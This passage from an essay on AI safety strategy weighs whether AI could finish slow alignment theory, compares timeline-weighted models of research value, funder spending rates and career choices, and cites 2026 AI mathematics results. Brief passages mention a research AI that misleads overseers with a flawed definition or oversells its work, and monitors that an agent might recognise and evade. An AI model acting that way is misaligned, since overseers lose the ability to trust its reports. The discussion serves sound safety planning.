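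So the two of them had left an exact question, whose correct solution any mathematician could recognise, and a proof that the answer would settle something people cared about. An alignment theorist with three years could aim to leave the same. For the shutdown problem, that would mean defining the terms, recording which definitions have failed and why, and writing tests that any proposed solution must pass. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly prioritised finding a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand it off, and evidence about whether it will ultimately work.

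Because an AI might take over a long project at an unknown date, the theorist running it should describe the problem and the failed attempts early and keep the description current.

Human work may save the AI surprisingly little time. In the earlier example, a programme requires eight years of work that must happen in sequence. If AI gets through the steps ten times as fast as people, it would need 9.6 months to complete the whole programme, or six months if people had already completed three of the eight years. Those three years of human work would decide the outcome only if AI had between 6 and 9.6 months to do research before dangerous systems arrived, since with less time it would fail anyway and with more it would succeed without them. A well-chosen question could matter in many more cases, because it might keep the AI from spending all its time on the wrong one.

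The numbers change if AI adds many parallel workers but completes successive steps only twice as fast. The same three years would then save eighteen months, but the AI would still need two and a half years to finish.

Some evidence also takes calendar time to collect. Another commenter gave the example of ageing research, where long-running records of slow processes will make it easier for AI to take over the work. The alignment equivalent might be a record of how successive generations of models respond to the same training method. An AI doing alignment research in 2030 couldn't reconstruct that record unless somebody had kept the models.

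### Who directs the AI labour

Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, pointed out that AI agents will finish a theory only if somebody assigns them to it. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a research direction, their agents probably won't pursue it, and the human work will have been wasted. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should concentrate on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their research would help. There may also be a period when agents are excellent at running experiments but poor at managing research. Companies would then hire human experts to supervise them, favoring people with recognized credentials or good relations with the company.

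Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter. No company has a large lead and the best models soon reach the public, so outside researchers can use them to pursue their own agendas. On this view, alignment researchers should learn to use AI researchers productively.

Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies would still control most of the computing power. Once AI could automate research, they would use more of that power for their own projects and sell less, so outsiders couldn't keep up. Finishing a theory sooner doesn't help if someone else builds a catastrophic AI first. Wentworth answered that one company selling access would be enough, and he doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all.

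But all the companies might have the same reasons to stop selling. Thane Ruthenis suggested that they might stop once their models became extremely useful for cyberattacks, or once running businesses with a model became more profitable than renting it out. A 90-day delay in public access might also eventually leave public models as far behind the companies' own as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Ruthenis wanted a trusted organisation to arrange early access and share it among alignment researchers.

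Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day, according to Aaronson (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The timing supports Wentworth's claim that no company is far ahead of the rest, but it doesn't show that outsiders can keep up. Quanta Magazine notes that the OpenAI model that refuted Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was not available to the public.

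By August, OpenAI's unreleased Astra model had solved ten major open mathematics problems, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By early October, at least one university mathematician was consulting an Astra model about a proof. Waiting a couple of months for access matters little to someone with a ten-year agenda, unless those are the only months when AI can finish the theory and is still safe to use.

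### Theorems that nobody yet understands

That mathematician was Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as Aaronson, her husband, had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, along with 371 other results.

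Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness", and cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. When she asked Astra what one crucial component guaranteed, the model had to assemble an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

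*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, certified the proof, so mathematicians could be confident in the theorem even though almost nobody understood why it was true.

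When Nesov wrote in 2025, AI that could complete decades of theoretical work was a forecast. It now exists for some kinds of mathematics. A theorist still can't use a list of successes to estimate the odds that AI will solve a particular problem. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company had tried other major problems and failed, and that none of the solved problems was a Millennium Prize problem. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem, about three months later, so failed attempts don't stay informative for long either.

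### Alignment problems with a checkable statement

Aaronson writes that the AI proofs put everyone who cared about "crisply-stated problems" in the same position as Moshkovitz. Few of the central problems in alignment are crisply stated. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether the definitions describe what people are worried about.

The shutdown problem shows why this is difficult. A theorist might start by requiring that an agent never interfere with its off switch and that it shut down when its operators press the switch. An agent that never does anything meets both conditions. The theorist could add that the agent must do its task as well as one without a switch. That rules out the idle agent, but another agent could meet all three conditions by building a second system that has no switch and will carry on with the task. Somebody has to notice this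 and add another condition, without being sure that it is the last one needed. AI might quickly prove a theorem about any of these versions, and Lean would accept the proof even if the conditions were incomplete.

Different parts of alignment research therefore need different kinds of checking:

| Task | A right answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that every agent of a defined kind allows shutdown | A valid proof | A proof checker |
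| Improve a monitor | It catches more planted misdeeds in new examples | An automatic test, if the agent doesn't recognise it |
| Show that a trained network fits the definition | Measurements of its behaviour and internal activity | Experiments, which leave some doubt |
| Choose the definition | It leaves out no important danger | Argument and the search for counterexamples |

Even a correct theorem about the right question may have little practical use. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for every operation on a set of quantum bits, there is some "oracle", a source of answers to classical questions, that would let a quantum computer perform the operation efficiently. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but one of OpenAI's October results proved that such an oracle always exists. The proof gives no efficient way to construct it. Similarly, a theorem that safe agents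 exist might not provide a way to train one. A negative result could be more useful. If AI proved that no agent can meet a proposed set of conditions, theorists could abandon those conditions years sooner.

How much of agent foundations AI can finish depends on what theorists would spend the ten years doing. The 2026 results are strong evidence for Nesov's view if most of that time would go to proving theorems about agreed definitions, but much weaker evidence if most of it would go to looking for the right definitions, as the shutdown example suggests.

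### Judging work that a proof checker can't

People may need some theory of their own just to judge what AI produces. This argument came up in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post about a donation to an organisation that supports unconventional alignment research. One commenter expected developers to ignore agent foundations and use much easier methods that depend on a slow takeoff. The commenter thought those methods would probably be enough if takeoff was slow, but that everyone would die if it was fast.

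The donor replied that agent foundations could be useful if people built AI capable of alignment research, halted work on superintelligence, and had that AI work out how to align superintelligence. Existing theory would then help human overseers evaluate the AI's output. The commenter called this the most persuasive current argument for agent foundations, but was still hesitant. People who know the existing concepts can check the AI's work if what remains is mostly laborious and uses those concepts, but human overseers may soon be unable to follow if it takes several new ideas, each building on the one before.

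Moshkovitz's experience makes the second possibility look realistic. Few people knew the Unique Games Conjecture better than she did, yet she couldn't follow the solution without help. She did have a Lean certificate, but someone judging an AI's new definition of agency would have no certificate and might be able to understand the definition only by asking the AI.

Theory can also go wrong without anybody noticing. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, wrote in the same discussion that it is hard to tell from theory alone whether it is making progress. She had seen intriguing lines of theory come to nothing because, without experiments, the researchers never had to turn their abstract ideas into something they could test. A thousand AI systems doing this research could make the same mistake much faster. A theory that already makes testable predictions about real systems is therefore better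 to hand over to them, even if it is less complete.

Several commenters on Nesov's post asked why anyone should trust the AI that does the research. One, posting as Haiku, thought it would be misaligned. Kabir Kumar said the plan assumed that an AI able to help this much would have few aims of its own. The danger depends on the task. A misaligned AI can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it can recommend a definition with a gap that only it has noticed. An AI could also mislead people without scheming, by overselling its work, as Greenblatt found current AIs often do.

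Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, guessed that short timelines make slow research about a tenth as useful. Giving future AI a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but researchers could have spent the same hours on monitoring, interpretability or policy. A flawed agenda might even entrench bad ideas, so it could be better to give future AI less guidance but make it higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification.

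Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists would like an argument that their work still matters. One test is whether the argument changes what they do. A theorist who accepts the argument but writes nothing that an AI could build on is probably not relying on it.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the estimate, relied on ratings by the company's own models and counted work that Claude led under human supervision.

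According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

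The two companies' figures are compatible because one measures who led pieces of research and the other measures how many code changes involved a person. At both companies, people still directed most of the work. Neither figure measures how well AI would do at developing a theory of agency over years of false starts.

METR's assessment of Anthropic has a similar limit. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated acceleration also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

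AI already does some alignment research of this well-defined kind. The automated audits that Leike described can run unattended overnight, and they produce a score that developers can try to improve.

Capabilities research has more such numbers. One is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be an assistant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. An AI that works on capabilities can try a thousand ideas and keep the ones that lower the loss. Theorists have no equivalent measure for a definition of agency. The same AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than slow alignment research, which would leave less time to finish a theory.

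Developers could lengthen that time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that uncertainty about alignment means AI must not improve itself recursively without human oversight. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that each company commit not to pass agreed limits, based on loss and other measures, until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models. While a company waited at a limit, it could use its existing AI for alignment research. Such a pause would be a milder version of the halt the PIBBSS donor had in mind, and it would help Nesov's plan more than a few extra months of theoretical work by humans.

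### What AI completion does to the break-even condition

The earlier break-even condition gave a slow project no value if AI arrived early. Let c be the fraction of its long-timeline value, V, that it keeps in that case because AI finishes it. With R standing for P(short) ÷ P(long), the slow project is now better than the quick one when:

V > (g + f × R) ÷ (1 + c × R)

As before, f is the good the quick project does if AI arrives early, and g is the good it does if AI arrives late. The table shows the value V must exceed when f and g are both 1.

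| Chance of early arrival | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.46 | 2.17 | 1.43 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.81 | 3.57 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

If c is 100%, the slow project is worth the same whether arrival is early or late, so V only has to exceed 1. Charbel-Raphaël's guess corresponds to a c of 10%. That lowers the threshold only slightly for someone who gives early arrival a 60% chance, but by almost two-thirds for someone who gives it 95%. It also means that a slow project never has to be more than ten times as good as the quick one, however certain early arrival becomes. Nesov's argument therefore matters most to people with very short timelines, who otherwise have the least reason to do theory.

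A value of 10% may be too high, because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI becomes good enough at research with enough time left, a 50% chance that someone then assigns it to the theory, a 40% chance that people can recognise a correct result, and a 50% chance that developers use it. The chance of all four is then 6%. If in half of those cases the AI would have developed the same theory without a human head start, c is 3%, and the threshold at a 95% chance of early arrival is about 13.

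AI might also do the work anyway if timelines are long, which would make doing it now less valuable. If AI can prove nearly any well-stated theorem by 2030 and transformative AI arrives in 2040, someone who spends the next four years on such proofs will only have made them available slightly sooner, so V for that work is much lower than it looks. The search for the right definitions keeps more of its value, unless AI becomes good at that too. A theorist who expects AI to take over the proofs should leave more of them for later and spend the time working out the right definitions and questions, whether transformative AI is three years away or fifteen.

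## Putting probability and leverage into one calculation

Few people have tried to estimate both probability and leverage. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt did so for AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years) and "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He built two models that favor opposite timelines when given the same probabilities.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Both models depend on how the value of extra work falls as more people work on a problem. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt considered problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. He assumed that people solve such a problem once their total effort reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. Since the threshold is unknown, he treated every doubling of effort within the plausible range as equally likely to reach it. If that range runs from a to b, the chance of success after z units of effort is:

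P = ln(z ÷ a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

One more unit of effort then raises the chance by:

1 ÷ (z × ln(b ÷ a))

Suppose alignment could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years. The chance of success is 25% after 1,000 person-years and 50% after 10,000, and each doubling of the work adds about 7.5 percentage points. An extra person-year therefore raises the chance of success ten times as much after 1,000 person-years as it does after 10,000.

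As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests using this approximation only if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing the problem's actual difficulty. The example passes because each tenfold range has a 25% chance. A problem with a large, predictable component would fail. If any solution needs at least 1,000 person-years of routine work, the first few hundred can't solve it.

### Two models from 2015

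The direct-value model assumes that research done today has no effect on how much research other people do later. It compares an extra unit of work aimed at each timeline:

value of soon ÷ value of later = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of the timeline, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort that will have gone into the problem by the time AI arrives. The last ratio is inverted because extra work is worth less when total effort is larger.

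The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Suppose people have already done h units of work on a problem, and the total grows exponentially. An extra unit today makes the total larger by a fraction 1 ÷ h, and it stays larger by that fraction from then on. With logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase is worth the same however large the total is, so the arrival date drops out:

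value of soon ÷ value of later = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (h_later ÷ h_soon)

This model assumes that growth never levels off before AI arrives, which Cotton-Barratt thought was probably unrealistic and too favorable to later arrival.

The inputs came from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked:

| Ratio | People who gave estimates | Estimates | Median |
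|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8, after a discussion | From 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, later to soon | 5 | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later to soon | 5 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the models give:

direct-value model: 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

growth model: 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

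So work aimed at early arrival has about three times as much direct value as work aimed at later arrival, but the later-arrival work is about one and a half times as valuable for the growth it causes. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere in between. He took the results as weak evidence that people should focus more on early arrival, and concluded that work on later arrival should aim mainly to attract more people and attention.

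The estimates behind the medians vary widely. The direct-value model gives results from 0.12, using all the lowest estimates, to 153, using all the highest. No one may have held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse a clear preference. He was more confident that neither timeline is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. An unusually good project for one is therefore often better than a typical project for the other.

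The average amount of research can also mislead, because the value of extra work depends on 1 ÷ r. Suppose a late-arrival world will see either 1,000 or 100,000 person-years of research, with equal probability. The average is 50,500, but the expected value of an extra person-year is the same as in a world with about 1,980. If there is a real chance that interest in AI safety will collapse before AI arrives, late-arrival worlds are more neglected than the expected size of the field suggests.

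### Why the old inputs need replacing

With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value model gives a tie when the probability ratio is 1 ÷ 15 (about 0.07), which means early arrival has 6% of the two periods' combined probability. The growth model gives a tie at 1 ÷ 3 (about 0.33), or 25%. The group's median ratio of 0.22, or 18%, falls between these two thresholds, which is why the models gave opposite results.

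Forecasts have changed a lot since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that several independent forecasting methods now give earlier dates, and advises decision-makers to treat the change as a real signal. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 puts 76% of the probability before January 2037, close to the end of the 2015 group's "soon" period. That makes the ratio about 3.2, nearly ten times the growth model's threshold.

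Putting 3.2 into the models without changing anything else would be a mistake. Anyone who moves the boundary between "soon" and "later" also has to re-estimate the effort and relevance ratios. The tenfold difference in total effort, for example, applied to a field with 20 years left to prepare for early arrival, and nine of those years remain.

In 2015, the median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on later arrival as on early arrival. That ratio may have reversed, because many researchers have since studied current AI models, and much of that work is most useful if AI comes soon. Nobody seems to have measured the current ratio, but with a probability ratio of 3.2, the growth model favors later arrival if people have done more than 3.2 times as much work on early arrival as on later arrival.

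### When the important decisions happen

tlevin's *Timelines to what?* offers a more recent calculation. It replaces the date when AI reaches some level of capability with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about it. Some of those decisions may come well after AI automates its own research, such as how to use it to improve civilisation. Greenblatt, for example, gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 but places only about 15% of the importance of decisions before 2029.

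The post multiplies Greenblatt's figures by its estimates of leverage, then scales the results to add up to 100%:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

tlevin calls this a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance adjusted for leverage". *Proposal for “Timelines to what”*, a short announcement of the post, reduces the method to three rules: use a distribution instead of a deadline, count important decisions instead of capability thresholds, and allow for leverage.

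#### A master's degree in public policy

The post's example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make this person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that.

Someone who simply assumed that transformative AI would arrive at the end of 2033 would rate the two options equally. Starting work now gives seven years at normal effectiveness, and studying first gives five years at 1.4 times normal effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven normal years.

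Weighting decisions by their importance breaks the tie in favor of the degree. Without it, the person can influence all the decisions before 2037, which have 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60 of the total importance. With it, they miss the first 0.15 but have 1.4 times as much influence on the next 0.45, which is worth 0.63, or 5% more. But including leverage raises the value of the decisions they would miss from 0.15 to 0.45, so starting work now is worth 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.90, while the degree is still worth 0.63.

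The multipliers come from an internal survey at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The arguments for larger multipliers seemed to tlevin about as good as those for smaller ones, so the next table shows what happens if the multipliers are wrong. Halving the advantage of early work means using 1.5 before 2029 and 2/3 after 2036, and inverting it means using 1/3 and 3.

The last column uses the same figures to compare two research projects. One is quick and helps with every decision until the end of 2036, but none later. The other is a theory that takes ten years and helps only with decisions after 2036. The number is how many times as useful the theory must be, before adjusting for leverage, to be the better choice.

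| Leverage | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Effect of the degree on impact before 2037 | Advantage the theory needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every period | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | +5% | 1.5 times |
| tlevin's multipliers | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | −30% | 6.8 times |
| Halved | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% | −7% | 2.5 times |
| Inverted | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% | +26% | 0.4 times |

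The decision about the degree depends only on the first multiplier, because the discount applies after 2036, when the degree no longer has any effect. Studying is the better choice only if work before 2029 has less than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so starting work now is better even with the halved multipliers. The decision about the theory depends heavily on the discount, and anyone considering such a project should spend more time on that number than the survey's respondents probably did.

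Greenblatt's 40% for decisions after 2036 may also be too high for an alignment researcher. If it includes choices people make after avoiding a takeover, such as how to share the benefits of AI, a theory of alignment may do little to improve them. The theory would then need an even larger advantage. Forethought's judgement that work against takeover has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years also supports a lower figure.

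This doesn't mean that many researchers should switch to short-timeline work. tlevin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort differs much from the one these numbers imply.

### How fast a funder should spend

A funder can bet on AGI arriving early by spending quickly, or on it arriving late by saving. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice with an imaginary funder who controls all the money for reducing risk from AI. Each year, the funder divides it between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return.

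Research and influence together determine preparedness, and the chance of success when AGI arrives rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years and gets more expensive as others compete for it, while research loses about 3% of its value a year. The model then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success across all arrival dates, after a discount for other disasters that could make the work useless.

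These are the average shares of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022) | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was actually spending at most 3% a year.

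A harder problem favors faster spending if timelines are short and slower spending if they are long. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat, lower part of the curve, where a little more preparedness barely helps. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder must spend very quickly to reach the steep part in time. If it is likely to take until 2050, the funder can let the money grow first and spend it later.

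In the model, betting on long timelines is rarely the best choice when AGI will probably come soon. In one exception, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success would be only 0.1% if AGI arrived immediately. Other disasters also have to be unlikely, and research has to be a good substitute for influence, because influence gained early fades. This is a version of the argument from hopelessness, and it requires a much lower initial chance of success than the model's ordinary "hard" case.

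The opposite bet can also make sense. With a 2050 median and medium difficulty, spending quickly is the model's best strategy if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is about to become expensive. Cook and Corlouer think this possibility deserves more study because no one can act on it later.

#### Limits of the spending model

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook estimated them and reports thinking about each for "at least five minutes", and sometimes no more than that. In a later test that allowed nearly all of them to vary, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results still favor spending faster than the community did, but by much less than the main results suggest.

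Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it doesn't properly include research by people outside the funder's control, especially on long timelines. Such research could make the funder's later spending redundant, or it could move a hard problem onto the steep part of the curve, where later spending would do more good. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that advances in AI don't change how productive safety research is.

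Some of the inputs are also out of date. More than half of the $32 billion that the estimates attributed to effective altruist donors belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. In the model, a funder with a tenth of the money should save more at first, because it can't yet spend enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

The model also assumes that research loses 3% of its value a year, which would leave about 43% after the 28 years from 2022 to 2050. Cook's guess was lower: 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. If only 1% stayed useful, research would be losing about 15% of its value a year, and work on current models would be a much worse choice for someone who expects AGI to come late.

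*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses an older and simpler model. Its optimal spending rate is also higher for shorter timelines, but never exceeds 5% a year. If the median timeline is 100 years, the optimal plan is to spend nothing for the first 50. Spending is slower in this model partly because it assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft that counted only survival, optimal spending was much faster and, under some conditions, used up the whole budget.

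Researchers can't save their labour for later, but they can use it to train other people. In a comment, the older model's creator tried this version with a median date of 2050, a field with 1% of the labour it needed, and returns of 20% a year on building capacity. In the model, the best strategy was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050. Like Cotton-Barratt's growth model, it shows how strongly uninterrupted growth favors waiting to do direct research.

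*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses the link between AI capabilities and safety research that Cook and Corlouer left out. It examines when a developer with a 12-month lead should pause and move computing power to safety. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have faded. In the paper's main example, the best starting date stays the same even if productivity triples during takeoff. The comparison leaves out the possibility that safety research also speeds up capabilities. It also covers only months within a takeoff, so it is only indirect evidence about a ten-year research programme.

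### Neglected worlds and hopeful worlds

Cotton-Barratt warned that much of his result came from assuming logarithmic returns. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of total effort, the direct-value model would give 0.22 × 1.5 × √10, or about 1.04, almost a tie. With no diminishing returns, the result would be 0.33, which favors later arrival.

Logarithmic returns and the logistic curve differ more deeply in how they value work in worlds where success is unlikely. Logarithmic returns favor the more neglected world, however low its chance of success. The logistic curve gives little value to work in a world where success is nearly impossible, so it can favor a world with better odds even if many more people are working there.

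One formula can include both effects. Suppose that doubling the total effort, z, multiplies the odds of success by 2^k, where k measures how steeply the odds rise. One more unit of effort then changes the chance of success, P, by about:

change in P = k × P × (1 − P) ÷ z

Dividing by z favors the more neglected world, while P × (1 − P) favors the world where the outcome is most uncertain. The next table assumes that both timelines are equally likely, that the problem is the same in each, and that late arrival gets ten times as much total effort. A leverage figure above 1 favors work aimed at early arrival.

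| Chance of success if AI comes early | If doubling effort doubles the odds (k = 1): chance if late | Leverage of early relative to late | If doubling effort quadruples the odds (k = 2): chance if late | Leverage of early relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.02 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 9% | 1.2 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 34% | 2.1 | 84% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 71% | 7.8 | 96% | 43 |

When k is 1 or less, early arrival always has more leverage, even if success is almost impossible. When k is 2, late arrival has more leverage if the chance of success with early arrival is below about 2.2%. So late arrival can have more leverage only if doubling the work would more than double the odds of success.

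People who are very unsure how hard alignment is should usually expect a low k. Under Cotton-Barratt's test, someone who gives no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30% chance can't have a k above about 0.54. A k of 2 would mean being 82% sure that the difficulty lies in one such range, and few people claim to know it that well.

But someone can be unsure how hard a problem is and still be confident that it needs some minimum amount of work. In the earlier example, a field of 500 people growing by 10% a year does about 1,650 person-years of research in three years and 15,900 in fifteen. If alignment needs at least 5,000 person-years, an extra one is useless in the three-year world, however neglected that world is.

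Even someone fairly confident of such a minimum may have more leverage if AI arrives early. Suppose the two dates are equally likely and the difficulty could otherwise be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years, as before. With logarithmic returns above the minimum, a researcher has more leverage under late arrival only if they are at least 83% sure that alignment needs 5,000 person-years or more. At lower confidence, the small chance of an easier problem gives early arrival more leverage, because so few people would have had time to work on it.

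## Which researchers should bet on which timelines?

These models count every person-year equally, but some people's usefulness grows much faster than others'. A senior researcher could do nearly as much this year as in 2036, while a first-year student could do far more in 2036 than now. So even if the two agree on every forecast, they can do best by preparing for different dates.

Suppose they agree that a unit of work has a decision weight of 0.6 if it is aimed at early arrival and 0.4 if it is aimed at late arrival. These weights already include probability, neglectedness and anything else that makes work matter more at one date. What remains is how much each person could achieve:

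| | Achieves if AI comes early | Achieves if AI comes late | Score for aiming early | Score for aiming late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 10 | 12 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Newcomer | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The senior researcher should aim at early arrival and the newcomer at late arrival, even though the senior researcher would achieve more in both cases. The newcomer has a comparative advantage in late arrival because the ratio of what they would achieve if AI arrives late to what they would achieve if it arrives early is 6, compared with 1.2 for the senior researcher. With these weights, late arrival is the better bet for anyone whose ratio is above 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

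The senior researcher would switch to preparing for late arrival if the weight on early arrival fell below about 55%, and the newcomer would switch to preparing for early arrival if it rose above about 86%. At a weight of 90%, both should prepare for early arrival. But if one of them still had to prepare for late arrival, it should be the newcomer, because moving the newcomer would lose 0.3 units and moving the senior researcher would lose 7.8.

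Delaney gives similar advice without the arithmetic. People at the leading AI developers and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described the trade-off in a May 2026 interview as two curves. A person's ability to help rises over time, while the neglectedness of AI falls, and he said the person's impact peaks in the year the curves cross. Strictly, it peaks when ability multiplied by the value of a unit of work is highest, which may be a different year. If that value falls by 20% a year, a person should keep building ability as long as their ability grows by more than 25% a year. A student might improve that fast for several years, but few people with fifteen years' experience could.

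### If everyone follows the same advice

The weights change as researchers choose which arrival date to aim at. If returns are logarithmic, quadrupling the work aimed at late arrival would cut its weight from 0.4 to 0.1, and the newcomer would do equally well aiming at either date. The senior researcher is much closer to switching. If work aimed at late arrival fell by a fifth, its weight would rise to 0.5 and the senior researcher's two scores would be equal.

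Ideally, the people with the highest ratios would prepare for late arrival, and others would join them until one more person would be equally useful preparing for early or late arrival. Nobody assigns people this way, so each researcher has to guess what the others will do. The forum post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers a method for choosing. One commenter worried that if every newcomer took a doctorate, the field would produce less research in the meantime.

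There are probably many such newcomers. If the number of full-time technical safety staff has grown by 21% a year, as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates, at least 44% of them joined in the last three years. A rule that assigns everyone with little experience to late-arrival scenarios could therefore move a large part of the field and so change the weights.

### Students and doctoral candidates

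A student's skills, judgement and contacts grow quickly, while knowledge of today's models and tools loses value. Todd suggests that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the multiple is 10, betting on AI arriving late is better unless early arrival gets more than 91% of the weight. But his figures are guesses about a government career, and a researcher may gain less. He also advises younger people to aim at medium-term scenarios, such as the automation of AI research in the early 2030s, rather than a date decades away.

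*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers an exercise for choosing which timeline to bet on. Readers write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk. They then multiply each plan's risk reduction by the probability of its date and choose the plan with the highest product.

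This leaves out what a plan would achieve at the other two dates, which can change the answer. The table uses later dates and invented numbers for a new graduate.

| Plan | AGI in 2028 (30%) | AGI in 2033 (40%) | AGI in 2045 (30%) | Product for the date it targets | Expected value over all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a research job now | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Train for two years, then do research | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.95 |
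| Take a doctorate, then lead a research group | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 3.26 |

The exercise favors the doctorate, which has the lowest expected value of the three. The post suggests combining plans, mainly for risk-averse people. But a plan that does fairly well at several dates can also be the best choice for someone who only wants the highest expected value.

#### Is a doctorate worth the years?

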